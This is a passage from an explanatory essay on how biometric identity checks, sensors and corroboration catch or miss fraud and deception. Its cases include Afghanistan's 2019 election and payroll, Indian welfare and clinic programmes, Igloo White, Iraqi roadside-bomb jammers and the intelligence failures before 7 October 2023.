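Population data can also undercount people. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (2025), Josias Láng-Ritter, Marko Keskinen and Henrikki Tenkanen compared five widely used maps with records of people resettled for 307 dam projects in 35 countries. The maps' population figures for the flooded areas were too low by an average of 53% to 84%, depending on the map. The researchers trusted the resettlement records because dam builders had to count people on the ground to compensate them.

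But compensation also gives people a reason to inflate a count, so inflated records may explain part of the gap. The maps covered 1975 to 2010, and newer ones use better images. Even if the true shortfall is much smaller, an analyst who compared such a map with an honest rural census could wrongly conclude that half the people in the census did not exist.

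## What fingerprints and face recognition can and cannot stop

A family can add an invented son to a census form because the census taker rarely asks to see him. Election officials, paymasters and ration shopkeepers can require people to appear in person, and many now check a fingerprint or face before handing over a ballot, salary or bag of rice. These checks use biometrics, the identification of people by body features such as fingerprints, irises or faces. People can lend each other phones and identity cards but not body features, so biometrics should make it much harder to invent people or count them twice. How well this works depends on what else officials record and what happens when a match fails.

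### Enrolment, matching and duplicate search

A biometric system starts with enrolment. A scanner or camera captures an image, software reduces it to a set of measurements called a template, and a clerk stores it with a name, a date of birth and anything else the authority wants to record.

When the person comes back, a device captures a new image and compares it with the stored template. Two images of the same finger are never identical, so the software scores how similar the new image is to the template and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold means the system accepts fewer strangers but rejects more people it should accept.

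A duplicate search looks for people who have enrolled twice by comparing every template with every other. For n templates, the number of comparisons is:

n × (n − 1) / 2

Comparing every record with every other takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 people, but about 1.86 trillion for the 1.93 million biometric records in Afghanistan's 2019 presidential election. If the software wrongly matched just one pair of strangers in a billion, it would report about 1,860 false duplicates. Unless somebody checks those pairs, the search will remove real people from the list.

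A fingerprint or face match is good evidence that the same person has enrolled before, but it is no evidence that the name, age, loyalty or entitlement in the record is true. If a clerk enrols a 15-year-old boy as 18, the scanner will match him to that record at every visit without detecting the false age.

The harm from a failed match depends on the purpose of the check. A false negative lets a wanted man walk past a camera undetected, while the same failure at a ration shop makes a hungry person look like an impostor.

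### Afghanistan's 2019 presidential election

Fraud had plagued earlier Afghan elections, so the Independent Election Commission introduced biometric devices for the 2018 parliamentary vote. It bought them in a hurry and trained staff poorly. When devices failed on election day, it accepted votes without biometric data. For the presidential election of 28 September 2019, it decided to count only votes with biometric data.

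According to *Assessing Afghanistan's 2019 Presidential Election* (Cookman, 2020), staff took each voter's fingerprints and photograph on a handheld device, which printed a sticker with a QR code for the ballot paper. Officials could then compare the number of ballots with the number of biometric records. The records did not include the voter's choice, so they could help establish how many people had voted but not for whom.

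Devices failed again in many places. *Afghanistan's 2019 Election (21)* (Adili, Bjelica and Ruttig, 2019) describes the commission's dilemma: rejecting unverified votes would disenfranchise people who had voted after a device broke down, but accepting them would let in fraudulent ballots. Some allies of President Ashraf Ghani wanted to count the unverified votes, while his main rival, Abdullah Abdullah, and Afghanistan's foreign donors wanted to count only verified ones. The commission kept to its rule.

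The turnout figure then shrank:

| Figure | Votes |
|---|---|
| Commission's estimate, 3 October 2019 | 2,695,890 |
| Biometric records received | 1,929,333 |
| After removal of duplicates | 1,843,107 |
| Final valid votes, February 2020 | 1,823,948 |

Adili (2020), in *Afghanistan’s 2019 Elections (31)*, concluded that the biometric rule had eliminated about a million votes and seemed to have deterred mass fraud. The claim about eliminated votes probably goes too far. The commission later explained that the early figures were estimates staff had phoned in and that some result sheets contained mistakes, so many of the missing votes may never have existed, even as fraudulent ballots. An earlier rough estimate, which Bjelica and Ruttig (2019) reported in *Afghanistan’s 2019 Election (11)*, had put turnout below two million. When the commission threw out the results of 2,299 polling stations,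 mostly because they lacked biometric data, it removed only 102,021 votes.

Still, the gap does not look like the result of random breakdowns. In the provincial figures that Cookman compiled, Baghlan, Paktia, Kandahar and Helmand account for 63% of the difference between the October estimate and the biometric records. Baghlan's total fell from 187,340 to 34,326, while Bamiyan's hardly changed. Officials auditing the 2014 election had rejected more than half the votes at 158 polling centres, and 87 of these centres lost all their votes in 2019. Fraud would explain this pattern, but insecure districts may also have lost more devices. Cookman could not determine how many of the excluded votes came from real voters.

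### Duplicates and photographs of photographs

Dermalog, the German company that supplied the technology, removed 86,226 records. Its breakdown, which Adili and Bjelica (2019) published, listed 47,527 duplicate faces, 37,006 duplicate voter numbers, 5,822 duplicate fingerprints and 5,141 records that staff had uploaded twice. Some records fell into more than one category.

The software found eight times as many duplicate faces as duplicate fingerprints. Photographs of photographs may explain part of the difference. One commissioner said that Dermalog had sent a list of 47,000 codes for votes with photo problems, including duplicate photos, under-age faces and "photos taken of photos". In the last group, staff had apparently photographed a picture or an identity card instead of the voter. The face can belong to a registered voter who never went to the polling station. Abdullah's campaign claimed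 that 50,000 to 70,000 votes with invalid photographs were still in the count.

The commission never said what threshold it and Dermalog had set for calling two records duplicates, so outsiders can't estimate how many of the 47,527 came from cheating and how many from strangers who looked alike.

### The dispute over polling hours

Another 102,012 records had time stamps from before the polls opened or after they closed. Abdullah wanted all of these votes excluded. The devices had no lock to stop anyone from changing the clock, and some stamps were months away from election day. Adili (2019), in *Afghanistan’s 2019 Election (24)*, published an analysis that sorted the records by their likely cause:

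| Likely cause | Votes |
|---|---|
| Polling that started slightly early or ran late without a break | 29,312 |
| Wrong clock settings, mostly a confusion of a.m. and p.m. | 53,903 |
| Possible irregularities, such as a device that stopped and restarted late at night | 13,949 |
| Inconclusive | 4,848 |

Wrong clocks convincingly explain at least some of these votes. The commission ruled on the records on 15 November, but the latest stamps read 28 November. It accepted 88,063 votes and sent the 13,949 possible irregularities for an audit, but did not make the audit's outcome clear.

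A second dispute concerned 137,630 votes that Dermalog's server had quarantined because the devices had reported fewer voters than the biometric data showed. Much of this discrepancy also had an innocent explanation. Devices at 2,105 stations had reported zero voters, although those stations had 115,371 biometric records in total. Dermalog said that a device sent a zero if its operator photographed the result sheet without entering any figures.

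Every category of disputed votes mattered because Ghani had cleared the 50% needed to avoid a second round by fewer than 12,000 votes. Documents that Adili obtained from within a group of international donors showed whom the disputed votes favoured. The last column below is calculated from those figures by removing one category at a time from the final result, assuming that all of that category's votes were still in the count.

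| Disputed votes | Total | For Ghani | Ghani's share without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast outside polling hours | 102,012 | 51% | 50.6% |
| Quarantined by the server | 137,630 | 58% | 50.0%, too close to call |
| From stations whose biometric data was at first missing | 27,641 | 89% | just over 50% |
| From stations where ballots and biometric records differed by six or more | 41,037 | 83% | 49.9% |

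The votes disputed because of the clocks could not have changed the outcome by themselves, because they split much like the rest. Votes from the smaller group of stations where ballots and biometric records did not match could have forced a second round. Such mismatches are also closer to what the devices were meant to catch.

The electoral complaints body ordered sample audits and recounts, after which the total changed by only 453 votes. Abdullah rejected the result, and he and Ghani held rival inaugurations in March 2020. They agreed to share power in May, much as they had after the disputed 2014 election, which had no biometric check on voters.

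### Ghost soldiers on the payroll

Afghan commanders and officials could also profit from "ghost soldiers", names on the payroll whose salaries somebody else collected. The United States paid much of the Afghan security forces' wages. In 2016, according to the Star Tribune, Helmand's new police chief said that when he called for support, he found that as many as 40% to 50% of the province's roughly 26,000 soldiers and police did not exist.

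By then, the Pentagon's agreements with the Afghan ministries barred it from paying anyone without a unique number linked to a complete biometric record, according to a letter from the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, SIGAR (2016). That year, the US military commissioned new payroll software, which was supposed to connect to the Afghan biometric database.

The connection between the biometric records and the payroll did not work. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) found that staff typed each biometric number into the payroll record by hand, and that the software could not check whether the number was authentic. Even if a soldier had given good fingerprints, a clerk could mistype the number or make one up. The military had paid the contractor $26.2 million by December 2018.

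The gaps remained when auditors compared the two databases for SIGAR's *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022). Among 175,195 payroll records, they found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 7,714 control numbers that did not appear in the biometric database. The payroll listed two people as born in 1900 and one as having joined the force in 2050. The US command had begun monthly checks in August 2020 that were meant to compare every record.

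These figures don't show how many ghost soldiers there were, because a typing error can give a real soldier a bad number, and a deserter can have a flawless record because he really did enrol. The new system listed 58,478 fewer people than the old one, according to Task & Purpose, which cited SIGAR's report of July 2020, but delays in enrolling real soldiers may account for some of the difference.

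Even a perfect fingerprint check in the payroll software would not have covered salaries calculated outside it. SIGAR questioned $232 million in salary payments made over about two years, and the US command had calculated $191.9 million of that outside the software. Pentagon officials also said that the Afghan finance ministry could change the payment data without detection as long as the total stayed the same. Meanwhile, from January to September 2020, soldiers registered in the system missed out on almost $55 million in pay.

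### Tuberculosis clinics in India

Neither the Afghan election nor the payroll had a comparison group, so it is hard to say how much fraud the biometrics prevented. *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* (Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons, 2019) used one to study tuberculosis treatment centres in urban slums across four Indian states.

Patients have to take tuberculosis drugs for months, and health workers record whether they do. J-PAL's *Connecting the dots from detection to cure* explains that workers have a reason to falsify the records if their pay depends on the number of new cases or on patients' results. The researchers placed biometric devices in randomly selected centres. The devices recorded when workers came to work and when patients came for treatment, and prompted staff to follow up with anyone who missed a dose. The researchers also used independent field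 visits to check the records.

Centres with devices exaggerated their patient numbers less, both in the data of the organisation that ran them and in government registers. They also concealed fewer interruptions in treatment, and their patients followed the treatment more consistently. The effects lasted, and neither patients nor health workers became less satisfied.

The devices suited this problem unusually well. The people with a motive to lie were the health workers, who could no longer record a visit without the patient's fingerprint. When a patient did not appear, the device sent a reminder to go and find him, so an absence led to more care.

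### Food rations in Jharkhand

Households in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand buy subsidised grain from local dealers, but some of the grain goes to people who aren't entitled to it. The state began to require recipients to prove their identity through Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and a family that failed the check could lose its grain.

In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used large randomised and natural experiments to measure both leakage and harm to legitimate recipients. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms.

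The fingerprint check did little on its own to reduce leakage, partly because a dealer can cheat a genuine customer. If a woman is entitled to 25 kilograms of rice, the dealer can scan her finger, record 25 and give her 22. The scan identifies her correctly, but the biometric data doesn't show the missing three kilograms. Leakage fell after the state added reconciliation, which meant subtracting from a dealer's new deliveries the grain he should still have had in stock according to the machines' records.

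From 2016 to 2018, the state had also cancelled ration cards that it attributed to "ghost beneficiaries", or households that did not exist. According to The Wire, a sample survey by the same researchers found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi doubted the gains. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, they argued that identity fraud had never been a serious problem in Jharkhand's ration system and repeated their earlier study's verdict, "pain without gain". They accepted most of the experiment's findings but disputed that reconciliation had reduced leakage. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their method in a reply. The two groups disagree much more about the benefit than about the harm, since both found that the checks shut out people entitled to food. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi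 named widows, the elderly and manual workers as especially vulnerable.

### Altered fingerprints

Some people change their bodies to avoid a match. Those trying to evade police and border databases usually want to hide an old record, and altering their fingerprints may be enough to do this without posing as anyone else. Yoon, Feng and Jain (2012) noted in *Altered Fingerprints* that researchers had given this problem very little attention compared with fake fingerprints.

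Ordinary quality-control software misses most altered fingerprints because an altered print can still produce a clear image. Specialised detectors look for unnatural patterns in the direction of the ridges and in the points where ridges end or split. In a test by Feng, Jain and Ross (2010), one such detector caught 92% of altered prints, compared with 20% for a well-known quality-control program, but the detector also flagged 7% of normal prints.

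Yoon and colleagues had better material, with 4,433 altered prints from 270 people in real case files, according to a later paper also called *Altered Fingerprints* (2018). Gottschlich (2015) reports that a detection method tested on such government data caught 66% of altered prints and wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal ones.

The detector with the lower catch rate would be far more useful at a border. Suppose that 100 of a million travellers have altered fingerprints, and that each traveller scans one finger:

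| Detector | Altered prints caught | Normal prints flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% caught, 7% false alarms | 92 | 69,993 | 0.1% |
| 66% caught, 0.3% false alarms | 66 | about 3,000 | 2.2% |

Most flags are still wrong, as in any search for rare targets. But an officer can often resolve this kind of flag by looking at the traveller's hands, which is quicker than investigating an accusation. Detecting an alteration doesn't reveal who the person is, so the officer still has to find that out some other way.

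### Masked faces

In 2020, the pandemic led millions of people to cover their faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests face recognition software, measured how masks affected the software by adding digital masks to existing photographs.

The first results, in July, covered software from before the pandemic. The best program failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked faces and about 5% of masked faces to the right person, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered*. Many otherwise competent programs failed 20% to 50% of the time on masked faces. At a gate that checks 10,000 genuine travellers, masks would raise the best program's wrongful rejections from about 30 to about 500.

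When people wore masks, the rate at which the software confused two different people stayed level or fell slightly. A mask could therefore help someone avoid recognition, but the tests produced no evidence that it would help him pass as somebody else.

Developers responded within months. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka tested newer software that November in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020). Error rates on masked faces had dropped by about a quarter on average, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. All the new programs still did worse with masks, which hid about 70% of the face, than without them, according to Route Fifty's *Technology getting better at recognizing masked subjects* (2020). Many programs made more errors with red and black masks than with white and light-blue ones, and NIST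 could not explain why.

These error rates are six years old and come from developers' first attempts, so current software may do much better. The digital masks were also neater than real ones, which slip, crease and cast shadows.

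## How armed groups adapt to sensors

Armed groups change their behaviour specifically to defeat the sensors watching them, and change it again when the army responds. Most people who wore masks, by contrast, did so for reasons unrelated to cameras, and developers of face recognition software took only months to respond.

### The adaptation cycle

An army may want to know whether a truck is carrying ammunition, but few sensors can measure that directly. Most measure a trace, a physical effect that usually accompanies the target, such as engine noise, heat or a radio signal. After a few attacks, the people being watched notice which activities seem to draw fire. They may also capture a sensor and take it apart. Once they know the trace, they can stop producing it or imitate it somewhere else. The army then adds a sensor that measures something different, or retrains any software that interprets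 the readings, and the cycle repeats.

The record of such changes is often ambiguous. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism report that militants used vehicles less after 2011, when US drone attacks on vehicles peaked. The timing fits adaptation, but a shortage of vehicles or a change in the drone operators' choice of targets could have produced similar figures.

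### Igloo White

North Vietnam supplied its forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. The United States could not send large numbers of ground troops into neutral Laos to stop the supply trucks, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. From late 1967 it instead used a network of sensors, code-named Igloo White.

Aircraft dropped most of the roughly 20,000 sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Acoustic sensors picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors, the most common kind, detected movement in the ground, and a chemical "people sniffer" detected sweat and urine. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacement sensors.

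A sensor's signal was too weak to travel far, so an aircraft circling overhead relayed it to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM computers there, then among the most powerful available, matched the signal to the sensor's position on an electronic map of the trail. The sensors lay in strings of five or six, so analysts could work out a convoy's direction and speed. If a convoy set off two sensors 200 metres apart within 40 seconds, for example, it was moving at 5 metres a second and would travel another 5 kilometres in about 17 minutes. An airborne command post then directed strike aircraft, which could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

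The sensors could not locate individual trucks. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the Air Force therefore used weapons that covered the whole zone where it believed the trucks were. A false signal could lead crews to bomb an empty stretch of road, and they might never know it was empty.

The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and tried to trigger others by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in trees. Wind, thunder, rain and frogs also set off the seismic sensors, so it is hard to tell how many strikes the tricks attracted. Some sensors were damaged or lost for reasons unrelated to deception. One microphone recorded a soldier's superior ordering him to climb a tree and fetch the sensor's parachute so that the superior's girlfriend could make a dress from it.

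North Vietnam could also avoid the sensors. Even at the height of the bombing, it built one or two miles of new road a day, and Igloo White did not cover every route. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected.

The Air Force nevertheless reported rapidly growing success. The table applies two discounts that officials used at the time to the number of trucks it claimed to have destroyed or damaged each dry season, when most of the traffic moved:

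| Dry season | Air Force claim | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most US officials, including Air Force officers, cut around 30% from claims of trucks destroyed. The latest claim, they added, far exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut 75%, but their formula was arbitrary. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported from its allies. He considered this a reason not to dismiss the claims out of hand, but not proof that they were right.

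None of these figures shows what the sensors alone achieved. The most effective weapon against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, which had its own sensors and found most of its own targets. The cost of the system is also uncertain. An old version of Wikipedia's *Operation Igloo White* puts it at about $1 billion a year, after $1 billion to $1.7 billion for design and construction. If the annual figure is right, the system cost $50,000 for each truck claimed in 1970–71, or $200,000 after the larger discount, and that assumes it deserved credit for every truck.

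### Bombs and jammers in Iraq

Insurgents in Iraq often set off roadside bombs by radio, using devices such as garage-door openers. US forces responded with jammers, which block the signal before it reaches the bomb. Some jammers transmit constantly on chosen frequencies. Others scan only the frequencies they are programmed to recognise and block any trigger signal they detect.

Bombers could defeat a jammer by changing frequency. They did this in Afghanistan after the US Navy developed the Acorn jammer in 2002, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*. In Iraq, the Americans recorded each new frequency in a huge spreadsheet, and specialists in the United States worked out new settings for the jammers. Atkinson (2007) reports in *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* that this took weeks, and by then the bombers had found more frequencies.

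A simple model shows why the delay mattered. Let s be the time bombers need to find a frequency that gets past the jammers, and r the time the army then needs to block it. The jammers work for this share of the time:

s / (s + r)

If the bombers need two weeks to adapt and the army needs six, the jammers work 25% of the time. If the army cuts its time to two weeks, they work half the time, even though the equipment is no better. The bombers also had an advantage in learning. A bomber who presses a trigger and sees no explosion knows at once that something has gone wrong, but the soldiers driving past may never know that their jammer saved them (House Armed Services Committee, *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization*, 2008).

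The jammers improved, and the Navy sent hundreds of specialists to help troops use them. Many bombers then gave up radio:

| Date | Bombs triggered by radio | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | About 75% | Wire still relatively uncommon but growing |
| Early 2006 | 70% in some areas | |
| Summer 2006 | Less than half | |
| Autumn 2007 | 10% | Simple command wire 40%; in addition, victims' own movements set off more than a quarter of bombs |

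The 2004 row comes from British intelligence assessments in *Military equipment (post-conflict)*, a chapter of the UK's official inquiry into the Iraq war. The assessments described the growing use of wire as a "concerted attempt" to counter jamming and predicted that better jammers would lead to even more use of wire. The Washington Times (2005) quoted a US military briefing that also said insurgents had quickly gone back to wire. The other rows come from Atkinson.

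US commanders had wanted this change and summed up their strategy as "Put them back on the wire." A wire leads to the person holding the other end, who has to stay close enough for troops to catch or kill him. The wire also gave the Americans something new to look for, and they tried to find it with airborne radar. None of these radars could both detect objects below the surface and produce a clear image. Iraq was also full of scrap wire, which caused many false alarms.

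*You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that insurgents carried out an attack about every 48 minutes in 2005, twice as often as the year before. In the first seven months of 2007, they carried out 20,781, or one every 15 minutes. Some bombers responded to heavier armour by burying large bombs under the road. These made up only 15% of bombs but caused more than half of coalition deaths early that summer.

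Pentagon officials preferred to count bombs per casualty. Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, who ran the Pentagon's organisation against roadside bombs, told Congress that each bomb had caused more than one coalition casualty in June 2003, but that by September 2008 insurgents had to plant more than nine to cause one. Metz (2008) called the improvement dramatic in *On the Enduring Capabilities of a Counter-IED Organization*. It doesn't show that fewer soldiers were hurt, because 900 bombs at nine per casualty hurt 100 soldiers, as many as 100 bombs at one per casualty.

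The House committee made this objection and noted that better armour and more tips from Iraqis also affected the ratio. By 2008 the number of bombs in Iraq had fallen sharply, but so had all other violence, after a change in US strategy, a Sunni revolt against al-Qaeda and a ceasefire by a major Shia militia. In Afghanistan, bomb attacks were becoming more frequent and deadlier. By then the Pentagon's organisation had supplied more than 37,000 jammers and spent over $2.3 billion on jamming. The change in triggers is good evidence that the jammers worked against radio-triggered bombs, but their effect on total deaths is much less certain.

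### Neil Johnson's model of shrinking intervals

The physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors thought that races like this one leave a regular pattern in the dates of soldiers' deaths. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, defined a "fatal day" as one on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. The gap between the first two fatal days is τ₁, and the nth gap is τₙ. In many provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq, the gaps roughly followed this curve:

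τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

The value of b measures how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days, the 25th is 20 and the 100th is 10. If b is zero, the gaps stay the same.

To explain the curve, Johnson and colleagues imagined a race between the insurgents, whom they called the Red Queen, and the coalition, the Blue King. After each fatal day, a coin toss moves the insurgents' lead up or down one step. In a random walk like this, the typical distance from the start after n tosses grows with the square root of n. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the gaps between them shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5. If the military did not respond at all, the lead would grow at every step and b would be 1, while a nearly perfect response would bring b close to zero. The values for real provinces were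 scattered around 0.5.

Provinces with a longer first gap between fatal days tended to speed up faster. The formula was b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25, where τ₁ is the first gap in days and b is the rate of speeding up, so a first gap of 100 days gives a b of 0.57. Planners could therefore estimate the dates of later fatal days from the first two, and the researchers reported that even their worst forecasts had the right order of magnitude. Some of this relationship may be a statistical artefact, because later gaps will look short beside a first gap that happens to be unusually long.

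The Pentagon's organisation against roadside bombs helped fund the research, and a later finding, in the version published in *Science*, seemed to favour its work. Insurgents pulled ahead of the military more slowly with roadside bombs than with other attacks. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that the military adapted better to bombs than to other threats. In Iraq, the gaps between attacks began to lengthen around the time the United States sent more troops in 2007.

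The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on a political science blog, questioned both the study's data and its explanation. The study counted only bombs that killed US soldiers, which the post calculated were about 2% of the roadside bombs that exploded or that troops discovered in Afghanistan, and 1.4% of those in Iraq. If the number of bombs triples while the share that kill someone falls by two-thirds, the record of fatal attacks will hardly change, even though both sides have adapted a great deal. The post also objected that the model left out civilians, whose help both sides needed, and that the researchers had not properly tested rival explanations.

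In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), Aaron Clauset and Kristian Gleditsch found a similar curve in the records of 910 groups worldwide. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days by its 12th and 21 days by its 25th. They argued that groups speed up through growth rather than learning, because attacks bring in recruits, who form new cells that work in parallel. If one cell takes 100 days to prepare an attack, ten cells can together carry out one every ten days, even if no cell gets faster.

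They supported this with data showing that larger groups tended to have shorter gaps, although the group sizes were experts' rough estimates and the data covered only 80 groups with enough fatal attacks. In a later version of the paper, they objected that the Red Queen explanation was hard to test because Johnson and colleagues had not specified how real events move the imaginary lead. Growth in the number of bombers would not explain the change from radio to wire, so that change is better evidence of adaptation in Iraq than the curve is.

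### Hamas before 7 October 2023

Israel watched the Gaza Strip with cameras, sensors and intercepted communications, but Hamas, which governed Gaza, surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Thousands of attackers crossed the border and killed about 1,200 people. Israel's military and its domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, published summaries of their own investigations of the attack in early 2025.

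The Israeli military's summary said that a false assumption was central to its failure before the October 7 attack. Officers believed that Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a large war. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the military concluded Hamas's deception had reinforced this belief. Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while it prepared to break through the border.

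Hamas also kept its planning off channels that Israel could monitor. CNN reported in October 2023, citing people familiar with Israeli intelligence, that a small group of planners had communicated for two years over wired telephones in the tunnels under Gaza. Israel could still overhear other members of Hamas, but most of them presumably did not know the date of the attack. Their ordinary conversations could have reassured Israeli listeners without anyone lying.

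On the morning of the attack, Hamas knocked out surveillance cameras along the border to slow the army's response. Disabling them during the months of preparation would have alerted their operators that something was wrong. Israeli planners had expected an invasion through at most eight points, but Hamas had more than 60 routes, DW reported. The attackers made 114 breaches in the fence under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

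Israel already had information about the plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynet reports that an early version reached Israeli intelligence in 2018 and that officers dismissed it as unrealistic, but DW reports that military intelligence was unaware of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered carrying it out. Israel received a more detailed version in May 2022, according to Ynet's *Jericho Wall*. That July, a senior officer concluded at a General Staff meeting that Hamas could achieve surprise only by disguising the attack as a drill, or by mistaking its own alert for an Israeli threat. He ordered preparations for war on the basis of the plan, but Ynet says no action followed. A sergeant in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, also warned senior intelligence officers that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to a study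 by IDA, an American defence research institute.

Hamas's activity the night before the 7 October attack looked like a drill. Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, Hamas gradually activated 45 SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents dismissed this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. But Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) says that Hamas activated far more cards than before, across a wider area. If the Shin Bet's account is right, the number of cards alone could not have distinguished an attack from an exercise, but if Israel Hayom's is right, the agents overlooked a real difference.

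The SIM cards were one of at least five warning signs that night. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. The signs were not independent, because a large drill could produce all five at once. If they had been independent, and each had appeared on one quiet night in ten, all five would have appeared together on only one quiet night in 100,000, and explaining them away one by one would have been a serious mistake. The officers needed evidence that an attack would produce and a drill would not, or a rule that troops should man the border during every apparent drill.

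Some past false alarms may have been attacks that Hamas postponed. Evidence that Israel gathered during the war indicated that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, around holidays in 2022 and 2023. An analyst who mistakes a postponed attack for a drill becomes wrongly confident that similar activity in the future is harmless.

At 3:03 a.m., the Shin Bet warned other security bodies that the SIM cards and other signs could point to an attack. Its chief also sent a small team south before the attack began at 6:29.

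In November 2025, an expert panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reported on its review of 25 of the military's inquiries. According to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the panel listed six main causes, including a false perception of Hamas and a failure to deal with the Jericho Wall plan. Hamas's deception clearly helped, but Israeli officers had also deceived themselves. Like Curveball, Hamas had an audience that already believed much of the story. The military and the Shin Bet were investigating their own failures and had reason to emphasise the enemy's cunning, so their admissions about their own assumptions are more credible.

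### How adaptation exposed Hezbollah and Iran

An armed group that abandons one technology has to rely on another, and its enemy may expect the change. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, feared that Israel was tracking its fighters through their mobile phones. In February 2024, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, urged fighters and their families in southern Lebanon to get rid of their phones. The group had already turned to pagers, which can receive messages without transmitting a location. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers in which Israel had hidden explosives blew up across Lebanon, and Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands, including civilians.

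Most people who bought a phone in Lebanon had nothing to do with Hezbollah, but Hezbollah had ordered these pagers in bulk for its own members. Although the pagers were safer from tracking than phones, they let Israel single out people connected to the group. Owning one didn't mean someone was a fighter, since Hezbollah also employed medical and office staff, and Israel couldn't tell from a pager who would be standing near it.

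The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Israel had tracked senior Iranians through their guards' phones during the war that June. On 16 June, Israel bombed a bunker in Tehran where Iran's top security council was meeting. The officials had left their phones behind, but some of their guards were carrying theirs. Everyone inside the bunker survived, though the bombs killed guards outside.

A ban on phones works only if everyone around the leader obeys it. Suppose a leader travels with 20 guards and drivers, each of whom independently has a 95% chance of obeying on a given day. All 20 obey with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so on most days at least one phone gives the group away. Having fewer guards would help, but would leave the leader less protected against an assassin.

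### What hiding costs

Hiding also makes an organisation slower and harder to run. Bombers who used wire had to stay near the road, and North Vietnam had to keep building new routes. A group that replaces phones with couriers may wait hours or days for an answer, and gives the enemy more people to catch. If a message passes through five couriers and each has a 2% chance of capture, the enemy intercepts almost one message in ten.

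Secrecy within an organisation also prevents members from correcting each other's mistakes. A planner who tells only a few people about an operation cannot ask the local commanders whether it will work, and the commanders cannot rehearse it fully without giving it away. Complete silence is especially difficult in large operations. Hamas's planners could avoid mobile phones for two years, but its fighters presumably needed them to coordinate inside Israel. Switching on their SIM cards gave Israel one of its last chances to stop the attack.

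## How authorities check reports without AI

An officer who receives a tip about hidden weapons needs further evidence to tell whether it is true, just as the Israeli officers needed more evidence to tell a drill from an invasion. He can look for corroboration, which is support from a second, independent source. Authorities can also change what people gain or risk by reporting, so that fewer of them lie.

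### What a second source adds

The system that screened a city of 1,000,000 people for 100 real targets flagged 90 of them and 9,999 innocent people. Suppose a second check examines everyone flagged, with the same error rates and with errors independent of the first check's. It confirms 81 of the 90 targets and about 100 of the innocent people. Real targets make up about 45% of the people flagged by both checks, up from under 1% after the first.

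A third independent check would leave about 73 targets and one innocent person. But each check also loses targets, so three would miss 27 of the 100, compared with ten for a single check. An army might therefore send a patrol to look at a house after one report but require three before bombing it.

If the second source only repeats the first, it confirms all 10,089 flags and the share of real targets stays at 0.9%. Even if it copies the first in just 10% of cases and judges the rest independently, it confirms about 82 targets and 1,090 innocent people, so only 7% of the confirmed flags are right.

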